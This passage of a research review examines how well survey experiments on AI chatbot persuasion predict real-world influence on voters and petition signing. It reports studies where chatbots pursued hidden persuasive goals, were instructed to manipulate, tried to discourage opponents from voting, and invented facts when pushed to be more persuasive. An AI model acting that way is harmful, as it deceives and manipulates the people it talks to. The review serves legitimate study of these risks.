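# Survey experiments and field evidence on AI persuasion: how far measured effects carry over to real settings

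## The kinds of evidence and what each one measures

Research on AI persuasion measures how much text from a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, changes what people think or do. Most of the measurements come from survey experiments, in which researchers pay people recruited online, randomly assign some of them to read a persuasive message or talk to a persuasive chatbot inside a questionnaire, and then ask everyone for their opinion. CBS News reported in *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) that a growing number of candidates in the 2026 US midterms were using AI agents to exchange text messages with voters, to record what they cared about and in some cases to try to change their minds.

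In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), leading AI models argued for one of ten British policy positions in conversations with paid participants recruited through Prolific. Among participants who returned for a second survey five to ten months later, the conversation had initially raised agreement with the position by 12.9 points on a scale from 0 to 100, and 1.9 points of that increase remained. It is unclear whether a campaign that offered the same chatbot to a whole electorate would move opinion by 12.9 points, by 1.9, or by far less.

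The experiment alone cannot settle that. Its participants had signed up for the work at about £12 an hour, the typical conversation lasted 14 minutes, and nobody argued the other side. In *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on two similar studies, Vargiu and Nai (2025) note that people outside an experiment often choose whether to engage with a persuasive AI, and that they also see competing messages, which they are free to ignore.

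### Random assignment and the average effect

The 12.9 points are still solid evidence that talking to the persuader changed opinions, because participants were randomly assigned to do so or to join a control group. The control group chatted with ChatGPT-4o about a non-political subject. Random assignment should make the two groups alike on average in age, party, temperament and everything else, including traits that nobody measured. If their opinions then differ by more than chance would produce, the conversation with the persuader is the cause. The average effect is the gap between the two groups' average opinions.

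People often answer a question slightly differently the second time they are asked. In a before-and-after comparison without a control group, a researcher would attribute that change to the chatbot.

An average effect does not show how the change is spread across people. A gain of ten points could mean that everyone moved a little or that a few people moved a lot. The average also covers only the people in the experiment. Random assignment makes the two groups comparable with each other, but it does not make either group resemble the people who would never have joined.

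### From a model's rating to an election

The table sets out seven kinds of evidence, starting with the one furthest from real influence on ordinary people.

| Kind of evidence | What chance decides | Who takes part | What the researcher records | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated ratings | Nothing | Nobody; a model does the scoring | A persuasiveness score | Pennies per text |
| Survey experiments on opinions | Which message or conversation each person gets | Paid members of online panels | Opinion ratings | A few dollars per conversation |
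| Survey experiments on actions | Which message or conversation each person gets | Paid members of online panels | Signatures, donations, effort | A few dollars per conversation, plus any money that participants can give away |
| Studies that recruit through ads | Nothing, unless the researcher also assigns volunteers to different chatbots | People who respond to an ad | Conversations started, sometimes opinions | A few dollars per conversation, most of it for ads and rewards |
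| Field experiments on live platforms | Which posts, labels or feeds people see | Ordinary users, often unaware of the study | Likes, shares, replies, sometimes survey answers | Little per user, but a great deal of access, engineering and ethical review |
| Observational forum data | Nothing | People who chose to post | Arguments and the reactions to them | Computing time and access to the data |
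| Election results | Nothing | Everyone who votes | Vote totals by area | Almost nothing, since the totals are public |

Automated ratings come from a language model that scores how persuasive a text looks, so they don't measure whether anyone changed their mind. Even human judges are a poor guide to whether a text persuades. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) cite earlier research in which the perceived persuasiveness of a message rarely tracked its measured effect.

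Survey experiments are popular partly because they are cheap. Chen and colleagues estimate that one chatbot conversation on Prolific costs about $2.39, including the participant's pay, the website's fee and computing. At such prices researchers can run many conversations, and Hackenburg and colleagues analysed 18,978 of them. The number is limited by the size of the panel, since Prolific had around 110,000 active users in the United States by Chen and colleagues' count, a tiny and self-selected part of the electorate.

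A survey experiment on actions keeps the paid participants and the questionnaire but gives people a chance to act at the end. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, recruited 14,779 British adults and had AI models urge them to sign real petitions, on subjects from nuclear disarmament to the welfare of pigs. To sign, participants had to go to a separate web page, enter a name and an email address, accept updates from the organisation behind the petition and press a button. The researchers counted only those who completed every step. In the first of the two experiments, participants could also donate part of a bonus worth between 50 pence and £4. Signing a petition requires slightly more of a person than marking a scale, and it is closer to what a campaign wants. But the audience is no closer to real life, and Hackenburg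 and colleagues warn of "captive attention" because they paid people to engage with the AI.

Chen and colleagues bought ads through Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, inviting people to talk with a chatbot. Conversations cost $3.68 each when the ads offered no reward and $2.64 each when they offered a dollar. The exercise measured willingness to talk, which was low. The ads offering a dollar were seen by 8,253 people and led to 73 conversations in which the user wrote at least twice. For the effect of each conversation, the team used the figure from its own survey experiments. A stronger design would randomly assign volunteers to a persuasive or a neutral chatbot, then ask both groups for their opinions.

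Field experiments study people where they already are. *Open Platform Field Experiments* (Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues, 2026) compares in detail the forms they take on social media. Researchers can run their own accounts, randomly assign a feature such as a warning label to some posts, and count the likes, shares and replies. They can ask volunteers to install a browser extension that rearranges or labels what they see. Or the platform can change the feed for a random set of users, as Meta did with outside academics around the 2020 US election. Users who do not know about a study behave naturally, but they also have not agreed to take part, so studying them runs into ethical and legal trouble more often than a survey does.

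Researchers who use forum data or election results analyze records of what people have already done. On r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum, users post an opinion, invite others to challenge it and award a "delta" to a comment that changes their view. These posts form a large public record of arguments between people who wanted to have them. Election results cover everyone who voted and record the outcome that a campaign cares about.

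### Closeness to life and strength of proof

Evidence lower in the table is not always more trustworthy. Suppose a party ran a chatbot campaign in a county and its vote there then rose by two points. The party probably picked that county because the race was close, and for the same reason it probably bought more television ads and knocked on more doors. Its opponents may have done the same. The vote total is real, but we can't use it to separate the chatbot's effect from the effects of the other campaigning. Forum records have a similar weakness. People who ask to have their views challenged differ from those who never would, and the challengers choose which threads to answer. A comment may look persuasive because its writer picked someone who was already wavering.

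Condom-Tibau and colleagues examined this trade-off in social media research by scoring six established experimental designs on nine properties, including realism, control over what people see, and isolation, which means that one person's treatment does not reach another. The scores are rough because they rest on the team's own judgement and use only three levels. Designs that scored well on realism tended to score badly on control, isolation and ease of replication. Survey experiments scored high on control and low on realism.

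A lack of isolation between groups can bias a result even when the random assignment was perfect. Suppose an experiment randomly assigns some users to see an AI-written argument and others not to. A user in the first group reposts it, and a friend in the control group reads it and is persuaded too. This shrinks the gap between the groups, so the experiment underestimates the argument's effect. This rarely happens in a survey, because each participant answers alone.

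Experiments that a platform runs on its own users are a partial exception to this trade-off, because they can combine random assignment, realism and very large scale. But the company decides which questions get asked, and outside researchers can neither start such a study nor repeat it. A well-run field experiment of any kind is usually the best single piece of evidence about real influence. Few exist on AI persuasion, so anyone who wants an estimate has to take the effect of a conversation from survey experiments and look elsewhere for what they leave out.

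### Receiving a message and accepting it

Political science has a standard way of describing what survey experiments leave out. In "Information, Values, and Opinion" (1991), John Zaller built on earlier work that treated opinion change as two steps. A person has to receive a message, meaning come across it and take it in, before accepting or rejecting it. Zaller extended the model to two opposing flows of communication, so that a citizen may receive one side, the other, both or neither. His book *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992) made these ideas widely known.

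A survey experiment skips the first step by using forced exposure, meaning that participants must read the message or talk to the chatbot to finish the study and get paid. Hackenburg and colleagues also excluded participants who dropped out before the conversation or failed a check on whether they were engaging with it. This was reasonable because they wanted to compare persuaders, and inattentive participants don't help with that comparison. But nearly everyone in the results had therefore received the message, so the 12.9 points measure acceptance.

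Chen and colleagues centre their criticism of the field on this missing step, exposure, and there is reason to think it matters more than persuasiveness. Tappin (2025), in *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness*, argues that widely seen content often reaches tens or hundreds of times more people than typical content, while even a very persuasive message is rarely tens of times more persuasive than an average one. If that is right, an ordinary message with a huge audience will usually have more effect than a very persuasive one with a small audience, and a study that measures only persuasiveness holds constant the quantity that varies most.

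In *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out* (2012), Zaller defended the model from his book of two decades earlier as sound, but conceded that the book had overemphasized the opinions it explained, which were the positions on issues that people state in surveys under the influence of political elites. It had underemphasized convictions that elites cannot easily shift and that citizens may not be able to put into words for an interviewer. Survey experiments on AI measure the same sort of stated positions, so a shift in them may be weak evidence about the convictions that decide a vote.

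### A formula for the effect per person reached

The steps between a survey and an electorate fit into one line:

**effect per person reached = uptake × effect among participants × persistence × share left after opposing messages**

Uptake is the share of people offered a conversation who have one. The effect among participants is the average change in those people compared with a control group, which is what a survey experiment tries to estimate. Persistence is the share of the immediate effect that remains at a later date, such as polling day. The last term is the share of the effect that remains after the other side has made its case. The result is the average effect on everyone who got the offer, including those who ignored it, which statisticians call the intention-to-treat effect. It is in percentage points if the survey measured the percentage of people who support a policy. If the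 survey measured an average rating, as in the British experiment, the result is in points on that scale and is not a share of voters.

Here is the sum with invented round numbers. A campaign offers a chatbot conversation to a million voters, and 10% accept, which makes 100,000 conversations. Support for the campaign's position rises by 10 percentage points among those who talk, a gain of 10,000 supporters. By polling day 40% of the gain remains, or 4,000 people. Opposing messages undo half of that and leave 2,000. Spread over the million voters who got the offer, the effect is 0.2 percentage points:

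0.10 × 10 × 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.2

If the survey effect was also 10 points, the real-world effect is one fiftieth of it. That ratio, 0.02, is the discount factor.

The multiplication can give the wrong result because the terms can depend on each other. The second term has to be the effect on people who would accept the offer, but a survey measures the effect on people who accepted an offer of paid work. If the chatbot mostly attracts voters who already agree with the campaign, and support among them can rise by only 4 points, the result drops from 0.2 to 0.08. If it attracts undecided voters who are looking for information, and they move by 15 points, the result is 0.3.

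Zaller's model gives one reason to expect such a link. According to *John Zaller's RAS Model*, a course handout that sets out its axioms, people who are more engaged with an issue are more likely to receive messages about it. People also resist arguments that clash with their leanings, but only if they know enough to notice the clash. So the voters who are easiest to reach may be among the hardest to persuade. Chen and colleagues provide a little direct evidence on AI. They compared transcripts and found that Prolific participants were more willing to engage with the chatbot than people recruited through Meta's ads, and they warned that their survey effect might be too high for a wider public. Paying more people to talk would raise uptake, but it would also change who takes part, and therefore the second term.

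The last two terms can overlap as well. Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed participants again after five to ten months, and these people had presumably met some arguments against the AI's position in the meantime. Those arguments may have caused some of the fall from 12.9 points to 1.9, so reducing the 1.9 further to account for opposing messages risks subtracting the same loss twice.

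## Reading the result of a survey experiment

Survey experiments measure the effect among participants, the second term of that formula. Three large studies published since December 2025 report effects that include 3.9, 10, 16 and 20.3 points. The numbers differ partly because the chatbots, countries and subjects differed. The researchers also counted different things, so choosing the wrong number for the formula can make the estimate wrong by a factor of two or three, apart from any error in uptake.

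### Chatbots arguing for candidates

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, tested chatbots on voters during real campaigns. In late August and early September 2024, they recruited 2,306 Americans from two online panels. Participants placed themselves on a scale from 0 (Kamala Harris) to 100 (Donald Trump), exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot, and then rated themselves again. The researchers randomly assigned the chatbot to argue for Harris or Trump, and to discuss either policy or the candidates' personal qualities. They also told the chatbot how each person had rated the candidates and instructed it to be respectful and fact-based.

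In the most quoted American result, a pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward Harris in conversations about policy, according to *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026), an account from Cornell University. The pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.51 points toward Trump. In 2025 the same researchers ran similar experiments with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles before their national elections, and the chatbots moved opposition voters by about 10 points.

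The team also tested a less familiar subject, a Massachusetts ballot measure on legalizing psychedelic drugs, with about 500 participants. Among strong opponents, the chatbot raised support by 14.8 points on a 0 to 100 scale compared with a control group. That comparison included only 99 people, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 6 to 24 points.

*Nature* published the referees' reports on the paper, with replies from its corresponding author, David Rand, in *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*. One referee asked why the effect was so much smaller in the US than in the other two countries. Rand and his co-authors suggested that Americans had already heard a lot about Trump, and that a two-party race might leave less room for opinions to change. They also noted that the chatbot in the US experiment had tried to make the other side's supporters less likely to vote. Trying to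 win these people over and keep them at home in the same conversation may have muddled its message. The data can't separate these explanations, so it's unclear which of the three countries best predicts the effect in a fourth.

### Facts, training and accuracy

In Canada and Poland, Lin and colleagues told some of the chatbots not to use facts or evidence. The Polish chatbot arguing for Karol Nawrocki moved people 5.2 points toward him when it could use facts, but only 0.4 points when it could not, an effect indistinguishable from zero. Telling the Polish chatbots not to tailor their arguments to the individual made no clear difference.

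Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) studied the same question on a much larger scale in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. They had 19 language models argue about 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults, who rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. A conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model.

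Bigger models persuaded more, by about 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them. Training for persuasion mattered more than size. In one method, the researchers trained a second model to predict how much each possible reply would change a person's opinion. The chatbot drafted at least 12 replies at every turn and sent the one predicted to change it most. This raised the effect of a small open model, which can run on a laptop, from about 6 points to about 9, level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Giving the chatbot personal information about the participant added less than half a point.

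Of eight prompts, the one that instructed the model to focus on facts and evidence had the largest effect, 10.6 points, against 8.3 for a prompt that only asked the model to be as persuasive as it could. With the fact-focused prompt, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under the other prompts.

Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 claims and found that the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. Waldron reports that Rand, who worked on both papers, suspects that a chatbot pressed for ever more facts runs out of true ones and starts inventing them. According to Vargiu and Nai, a set-up that combined every persuasive technique moved opinion by 16 points on average. A campaign that has to answer for false statements might avoid that set-up, in which case a reader should use a lower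 number to estimate the campaign's effect.

The advantage of fact-heavy prompts may not hold for every model. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) reused the exact prompt from the British study and found no overall gain. The prompt slightly increased the persuasive effect of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 but cut that of OpenAI's GPT-5 from 20.4 percentage points to 11.0. A prompt's effect in one study is therefore a poor basis for adjusting the result of a study that used a different model.

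### Chatbots compared with campaign ads

The chatbot's 3.9-point shift was roughly four times the effect of ads that researchers had tested during the 2016 and 2020 elections. But the chatbot and the ads were tested in different studies, with different participants and questions. Chen and colleagues objected to this comparison and tested a chatbot and an ad side by side.

In August 2025, researchers recruited 12,988 Americans through Prolific. Some watched a real 43-second ad in favour of letting illegal immigrants pay in-state tuition at state colleges, others talked to one of four chatbots that argued for the same policy, and a third group watched an unrelated video. Compared with the third group, the ad raised the share of people who supported the policy by 13.5 percentage points, and the chatbots raised it by 20.3. Because people were randomly assigned to the groups and all answered the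 same question, the difference of almost 7 points is unlikely to come from who was in each group or how support was measured.

The second topic was a $15 federal minimum wage, which the chatbots argued against. A technical fault made the ad appear as a blank page, so Chen and colleagues moved the people assigned to watch it into the placebo group. This left no ad group to compare with the chatbots.

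For comparison, the researchers used an earlier Yale study, in which the same kind of ad had an effect of 9.7 points under nearly identical conditions. The participants in that study were slightly older and differed in their politics, so the researchers gave more weight to those who resembled the new sample and less to the rest. This lowered the ad's estimated effect to 5.9 points, compared with 13.6 for the chatbots.

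The chatbots' estimated advantage over the ad depends heavily on the adjustment. They are 1.4 times as persuasive using the ad's unadjusted effect of 9.7, close to the 1.5 times found on immigration, and 2.3 times as persuasive using the adjusted 5.9. The immigration result deserves more trust because weighting can correct only for traits that both studies measured, and the two studies were run at different times. These results supersede the earlier Yale study, which found no significant difference between a chatbot and campaign ads.

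A second experiment, with 6,157 people in November 2025, brought the number of models tested to seven but had no ad group, so only four of the seven have been compared directly with an ad. The comparison also tests each format as campaigns might use it, without holding time constant. The ad took 43 seconds, while a typical conversation ran to seven turns and more than 600 words from the chatbot, with a limit of 500 seconds. The ad may well have been more persuasive per minute.

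In *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, a commentary on the two December papers, Argyle (2025) called the technology persuasive, "although not extraordinarily" so. An effect one and a half times as large as that of a short video fits that description well.

### Points on a scale and shares of people

Here are some of the headline numbers with the details that a reader needs.

| Result | Size | Unit | Compared with | People counted |
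|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues, US | 3.9 | Points on a 0–100 scale | Their own earlier ratings | Likely Trump voters who discussed policy with the pro-Harris chatbot |
| Lin and colleagues, US | 2.9 | Points on a 0–100 scale | People who talked to the opposing chatbot | Everyone |
| Lin and colleagues, Canada | 10.0 | Points on a 0–100 scale | People who talked to the opposing chatbot | Everyone whose chatbot could use facts |
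| Vargiu and Nai on the most persuasive British set-up | 16 | Points on a 0–100 scale | A control group | Everyone |
| Chen and colleagues, immigration | 20.3 | Percentage points | People who watched an unrelated video | Everyone |

The first thing to check is the unit, because its label can mislead. Hackenburg and colleagues use "pp", for percentage points, to mean points on a scale from 0 to 100, and Chen and colleagues use "scale points" to mean the share of people who agree. It's safer to look up the question that participants answered.

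A 4-point shift on a 100-point preference scale changes someone's vote only if it takes them past the midpoint, so it can't be read as 4% of votes. Suppose that, of 100 likely Trump voters, 60 rate their preference for Trump over Harris at 100, 20 at 90, 12 at 75, six at 60 and two at 52. If a chatbot moves each of them 4 points toward Harris, the two at 52 cross the midpoint to 48, and the other 98 still prefer Trump. If people vote as they rate, Harris gains 2% of likely Trump voters. That is 1% of all votes if likely Trump voters are half the electorate and all of them have the conversation.

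The same average change could also come from large changes in a few people. Suppose eight of the people at 75 move to 25 and nobody else moves. The average again falls by 4 points (8 × 50 ÷ 100 = 4), but now 8% have switched sides. No general formula converts the average change into the share of people who switch, because that share depends on how many people start near the middle and on who moves.

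One of the *Nature* referees made this objection, noting that a move from 100 to 98 concedes very little. In reply, Rand and his co-authors cited the answers people gave when asked separately how they would vote if the election were held that day. The share choosing Harris rose by 2.1 percentage points among people who talked to the pro-Harris chatbot, and the share choosing Trump rose by 1.4 points among those who talked to the pro-Trump chatbot. These figures include conversations about personality as well as policy, so they aren't exactly comparable with the 3.9, but they are the better starting point for anyone interested in votes.

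Nai and Vargiu, who reviewed the paper and then wrote a commentary on it, worried that a scale with one candidate at each end might inflate the effect by forcing people to contrast the two. The authors replied that the vote question allowed for other candidates and for staying at home, and showed similar effects. That is a fair reply for the United States, but in Poland the wording made more of a difference. Compared with the opposing chatbot, the pro-Nawrocki chatbot raised his share by 6.3 percentage points when people could choose any first-round candidate. The same conversations raised it by 13.3 points when the question was about a runoff between the two leading candidates.

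The study by Chen and colleagues shows that the share of people a chatbot wins over depends on where they start as well as how far they move. Participants answered on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The chatbots moved them by 0.57 of a point on immigration and 0.52 on the minimum wage, or about 14 and 13 points on a scale from 0 to 100. But the share of people who ended up on the chatbot's side rose by 20.3 percentage points on immigration and only 13.6 on the minimum wage. On the immigration question, which was about tuition, participants began near the middle, so a small shift was enough for many of them to change sides. On the minimum wage they began firmly in favour, at about 4.2 out of 5, and many who moved were still in favour afterwards.

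### The comparison group

The American candidate experiment had no neutral group. Every participant talked to a chatbot that supported either Harris or Trump, and the 2.9 points in the table are the difference between the two groups afterwards. If each chatbot moved its group by the same amount, that amount was about 1.4 points. In Canada and Poland the difference was about 10 points, and each chatbot moved people about 5 points from where they had started. A campaign deploys only one of the two chatbots, so it can't expect an effect as large as the difference between the groups.

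The roughly 10-point shift that Waldron reports for Canada and Poland is how far opposition voters moved, a different result that happens to be the same size. A reader who takes it for the average effect of one chatbot on everybody will overestimate that effect by about a factor of two.

When a study measures change by comparing people with their own earlier answers, the result also includes drift that a control group would cancel out. This drift distorts results most at the ends of a scale, where people can only move one way and a slightly careless answer looks like persuasion. In the Canadian data, Carney supporters who had said they were 100% certain to vote came out 1.2 points less certain after talking to the pro-Carney chatbot. It is more likely that some of them didn't push the slider all the way to the end the second time than that the chatbot put them off voting. An opponent who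 starts at 100 on the candidate scale could do the same, and the change would count as persuasion by the chatbot.

The control group's activity also affects the estimate. In the British experiment with the 12.9-point effect, the control group had a non-political chat, so the comparison removes any effects of chatting itself, such as fatigue or good humour. Chen and colleagues' control group watched a 30-second video, so their estimate includes them. These effects are probably small next to a result of 20 points, but they could matter for one of 2 or 3.

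### Opponents or everyone

Persuasion experiments tend to show their largest effects among people who disagree at the start, since people who already agree have little room to move. The most persuasive British set-up moved participants by 16 points on average, and those who initially disagreed by 26. The number used in the formula should match the audience.

In the second experiment by Chen and colleagues, every participant started out disagreeing with the chatbot's position, because the researchers did not allow neutral answers and always assigned the chatbot to argue against the participant's stated view. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed the stated position of 18.7% more people than the placebo did, and the figure for xAI's Grok 4 was 11.8%. These figures don't measure the effect on undecided people, whom a campaign may care about most.

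The 3.9-point American result is even narrower. It covers one chatbot, one party's voters and one kind of conversation, the combination in which persuasion was strongest. When the largest of several group effects becomes the headline, it is usually somewhat too high, because chance partly determines which effect is largest. Across all participants, each chatbot moved people by about 1.4 points.

A referee made a related complaint that the paper reported more than 40 statistical models without correcting for the false positives that so many tests produce. The authors first argued that no correction was necessary because they had registered their main predictions in advance, but they added one in the next round. The main results survived, and the authors dropped a claim about the difference between strong supporters and strong opponents of psychedelics. Such corrections change how confident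 we can be that an effect exists but don't shrink the estimate, so a headline estimate chosen for its size is still too high.

The checklist should also include when the effect was measured. The table shows only immediate effects, and in both December papers only about a third to two fifths of the effect remained after about a month.

### A paid and attentive panel

The participants in these studies took the task seriously. In the American experiment, their first messages to the chatbot averaged 32 words, and later ones were only slightly shorter. Of the 2,306 participants, 65 failed an attention check. When Lin and colleagues excluded them, the difference between the two groups rose from 2.88 points to 2.98. Careless participants therefore did not distort the result, but there were too few of them to show how a mostly careless audience would respond.

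The panels also differ from voters in ways that may affect persuasion. Chen and colleagues' participants were about 39 years old on average, younger than the typical American voter, and about 61% were women. In the Polish experiment, older people were persuaded less. Lin and colleagues found larger effects among people who trust AI and smaller ones among people involved in politics. These analyses were exploratory. If the patterns are real, a young panel of people who are happy to talk to a chatbot will show a larger effect than voters as a whole would. Rand and his co-authors accepted that people who sign up for such studies may be easier to persuade.

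### Guessing what the researchers want

Participants may work out what a study is about and give the answer they think the researchers want. This behavior, called a demand effect, would inflate the measured change in opinion and would not occur outside the survey.

Accounts differ on what Lin and colleagues' participants knew. According to a press release carried by Nature Asia (2025), they knew that the AI would try to persuade them. According to the methods text that Rand quotes in the replies to the referees, the researchers told them that the study was meant to see how humans and AI interact, and that the AI was neutral. The methods text is closer to the source. The difference may not matter much for whether participants guessed the study's purpose, since anyone would notice that a chatbot was praising one candidate.

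The evidence on demand effects in these studies is indirect, but some of it is useful. Participants can tell which candidate a pro-Nawrocki chatbot is promoting whether or not it uses facts, so if they were simply being obliging, both versions should have worked about equally well. The version that used facts moved them 5.2 points, compared with 0.4 for the version that didn't. People may feel more obliged to go along with a good argument than a poor one, so this doesn't rule out demand effects, but it makes them an unlikely explanation for most of the shift.

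The comparison with ads also helps, because a political ad's purpose is at least as obvious as a chatbot's. If ad viewers and chatbot users were equally eager to please the researchers, the 13.5-point and 20.3-point results would both be inflated, but the difference between them would remain.

The measured effects could also be too small, because all three studies asked for people's opinions before and after, and some participants may have repeated their first answer to look consistent. A direct test would be to tell a random half of the participants what result the researchers expect and see whether the effect grows. No one has yet run this test on conversations like these, so the size of the error is still a matter of judgement.

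Calling the AI neutral may have led the survey to overestimate how persuasive an openly partisan chatbot would be. A voter who gets a message from a campaign's chatbot usually knows, or can guess, who is behind it, and that could make them more suspicious. Rand and his co-authors cite work in which it made no difference whether people believed they were talking to a human or an AI, but this doesn't show whether it matters if people believe they are talking to the other party.

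### Dropout

Random assignment makes the groups alike at the start, but dropout can undo that. If people who dislike being argued with close the window, those who remain in the chatbot group are more agreeable than the control group, and the comparison overstates how much the chatbot persuaded people.

Dropout can't have mattered much in the immigration experiment. Between 1.4% and 2.0% of the people assigned to a chatbot gave no final answer, compared with 0.25% in the placebo group. In the worst case, where everyone missing from the chatbot group opposed the policy and everyone missing from the placebo group supported it, the 20.3-point effect would fall by less than two points. If 20% were missing from the chatbot group and half of those who stayed supported the policy, the same assumptions would reduce the effect by 10 points, or about half. This calculation is worth doing whenever a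 paper reports dropout by group.

Of the 2,457 Americans who finished the opening questions in the candidate experiment, 151 (about 6%) did not complete the study. When a referee asked at what point they had left, the authors couldn't say, because their software saved only complete conversations. They found that dropout was about equal in the pro-Harris and pro-Trump groups, which protects the comparison between the two chatbots. But both groups had to talk to an AI, so both probably lost people with little patience for it. In that case, the result describes only people willing to finish the conversation.

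## Measuring actions as well as opinions

Many doubts about survey answers arise because participants give up nothing when they choose a rating. They can move a slider ten points out of politeness or by accident. Signing a petition under a real name or giving up part of a bonus requires a small sacrifice, so it is better evidence that the conversation mattered to the person. Actions are also easier to count, because researchers don't have to convert signatures into a share of people, as they do with shifts on a scale.

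Actions are imperfect measures of persuasion too. People may sign a petition to please the researchers, and more signatures don't necessarily mean that anyone has changed their mind. Suppose 100 people talk to a chatbot about a petition that 60 of them already support, and 20 of those supporters would have signed anyway. If the chatbot gets another 12 supporters to sign, the signing rate rises by 12 percentage points without any change in opinion. Political scientists call this mobilisation and distinguish it from persuading people who disagree.

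### Signing real petitions

Hackenburg and colleagues ran their two petition experiments in September 2025, with 8,000 participants, and March 2026, with 9,950. Some people took part in both. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of eight petitions that British organisations were running, such as Liberty's against facial recognition. Most participants then talked for about seven minutes with a leading AI model instructed to get them to sign without revealing that aim. About a fifth talked to an AI about a neutral subject such as recycling. Everyone could then sign, so the results show what the persuasive conversation adds to a direct request with easy access to the petition page.

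The conversation raised the share of people who signed a petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. The second experiment used some newer models, some different petitions and prompts written specifically to get people to act, so the larger effect can't be attributed to any one of these changes.

Effects on money and effort look smaller. In the first experiment, participants who had talked to the persuader gave an average of 8 pence more of their bonus to the organisation behind the petition, or 12 pence more when the bonus was £2 or £4. They could also click up to 100 times to earn the organisation 3 pence a click, and the conversation added only 2.3 clicks. When the child poverty petition was excluded, that effect was too small to distinguish from chance. At the end, participants could redirect the money they had raised to GiveWell, which evaluates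 charities. Those who had talked to the persuader were 11.3 percentage points more likely to leave it where it was, a choice that cost them nothing. The units differ, so the effects can't be compared exactly, but the AI seems to have had more effect on actions that took little money or effort than on those that took more.

The AI changed opinions mainly among people who had not supported the petition, but it gained signatures mainly among people who had. A check by Hackenburg and colleagues suggested that supporters' opinions moved less for some reason other than a lack of room to move up the scale. The analysis was exploratory, so the difference between the two groups needs a test designed for it.

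If this result holds up, it matters for anyone estimating a campaign's effect. A voter who switches from one candidate to the other changes the margin by two votes, and a supporter who votes instead of staying home changes it by one, but the supporter may be much easier to persuade. Supporters are probably also the people most willing to talk to a campaign's chatbot. A sympathetic audience lowers the effect on opinions but may raise the effect on actions, so the formula needs separate estimates for opinions and actions.

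### Whether opinion change predicts action

Hackenburg and colleagues also report that the AI's effects on opinions and on actions are uncorrelated. They compared each version of the persuader's average effect on support for the petition with its average effect on signing. Across the 15 versions in the first experiment, which combined five models with three kinds of prompt, the correlation was 0.05, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect positive one. Across the eight persuasion strategies in the second experiment, it was 0.18.

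Correlations based on so few points are very imprecise. The standard formula gives a 95% confidence interval of about −0.47 to 0.55 for the first experiment and −0.60 to 0.79 for the second. The results are therefore compatible with either no relationship or a fairly strong positive one, though the first experiment rules out a near-perfect match.

Each point is also an estimate. Each of the 15 versions had roughly 430 people, out of about 6,400 in total, and the signing rate in a group of that size can be off by almost 5 percentage points either way. This noise pulls the measured correlation toward zero even when the true effects are correlated.

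The effects also fell in a narrow range. All eight strategies in the second experiment raised signing, by between 16.2 and 23.7 percentage points, so we can learn little from the correlation about how a strong persuader compares with a weak one. Adding one data point for a persuader with no effect on opinions or signatures would make the correlation clearly positive.

The better evidence that opinions and actions respond to different things comes from prompts that tell the AI to supply facts about the issue. In the first experiment, this kind of prompt raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for prompts drawn at random from a pool of 200, but it did no better on signatures. In the second, it was among the best strategies for changing opinions but the worst for signatures, at 16.2 points against about 20 for the others. The researchers preregistered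 this comparison, which had about 1,000 people on one side and 7,000 on the other. The most effective strategy for signatures let the model combine all the techniques, and the second most effective, at 21.2 points, was getting people to plan when, where and how they would act.

Earlier research on persuasive messages gives more support for using opinion measures. *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes* (O'Keefe, 2021) compared results from 317 studies covering 22 ways of varying a message. The results for which version worked better were "strikingly similar" whether researchers measured attitudes, intentions or behaviour. Those studies predate today's chatbots, but they provide far broader evidence than two experiments with 23 data points between them.

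Google DeepMind researchers got mixed results when they measured both opinions and actions. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) ran nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Some participants talked to the company's Gemini 3 Pro model, which had a hidden goal, and others read cards that favoured the same side. On investments, the model did better than the cards at changing people's views and at getting them to stake bonus money on their chosen strategy. On health supplements, the model changed more people's preferences than the cards did when it had instructions to manipulate them, but it got no more of them to give up part of a bonus for a trial. On public policy, it did better than the cards on opinions and on willingness to sign a petition, but not on donations.

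The cards were persuasive too, so a null result here means only that the model did no better than the cards. The petitions also came from invented organisations and promised anonymity, so they were a weaker test than the British petitions. Even so, the same model changed opinions in all three areas but affected actions only in some cases, and no single conversion rate from opinions to actions could fit all of these results.

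A study that ranks models by opinion change, such as the comparison by Chen, Kalla and Le, is good evidence of how the models affect opinions but weak evidence of how they affect actions. If one model moves opinion two or three points more than another, we have little reason to expect it to collect more signatures. Large differences in opinion change are more likely to carry over to actions.

### AI against trained persuaders

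One large gap between AI and human persuaders did carry over from opinions to actions, in the experiments behind the 12.9-point effect on British policy opinions. Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with five groups of human persuaders. The best performers in every group except the randomly chosen laypeople could earn prizes of up to £1,000, and the canvassers were also paid £140 an hour.

| Human persuaders | Number | Preparation | Increase in agreement (points out of 100) | AI's lead (points) |
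|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laypeople chosen at random | 132 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a tournament of 1,154 laypeople | 87 | The tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
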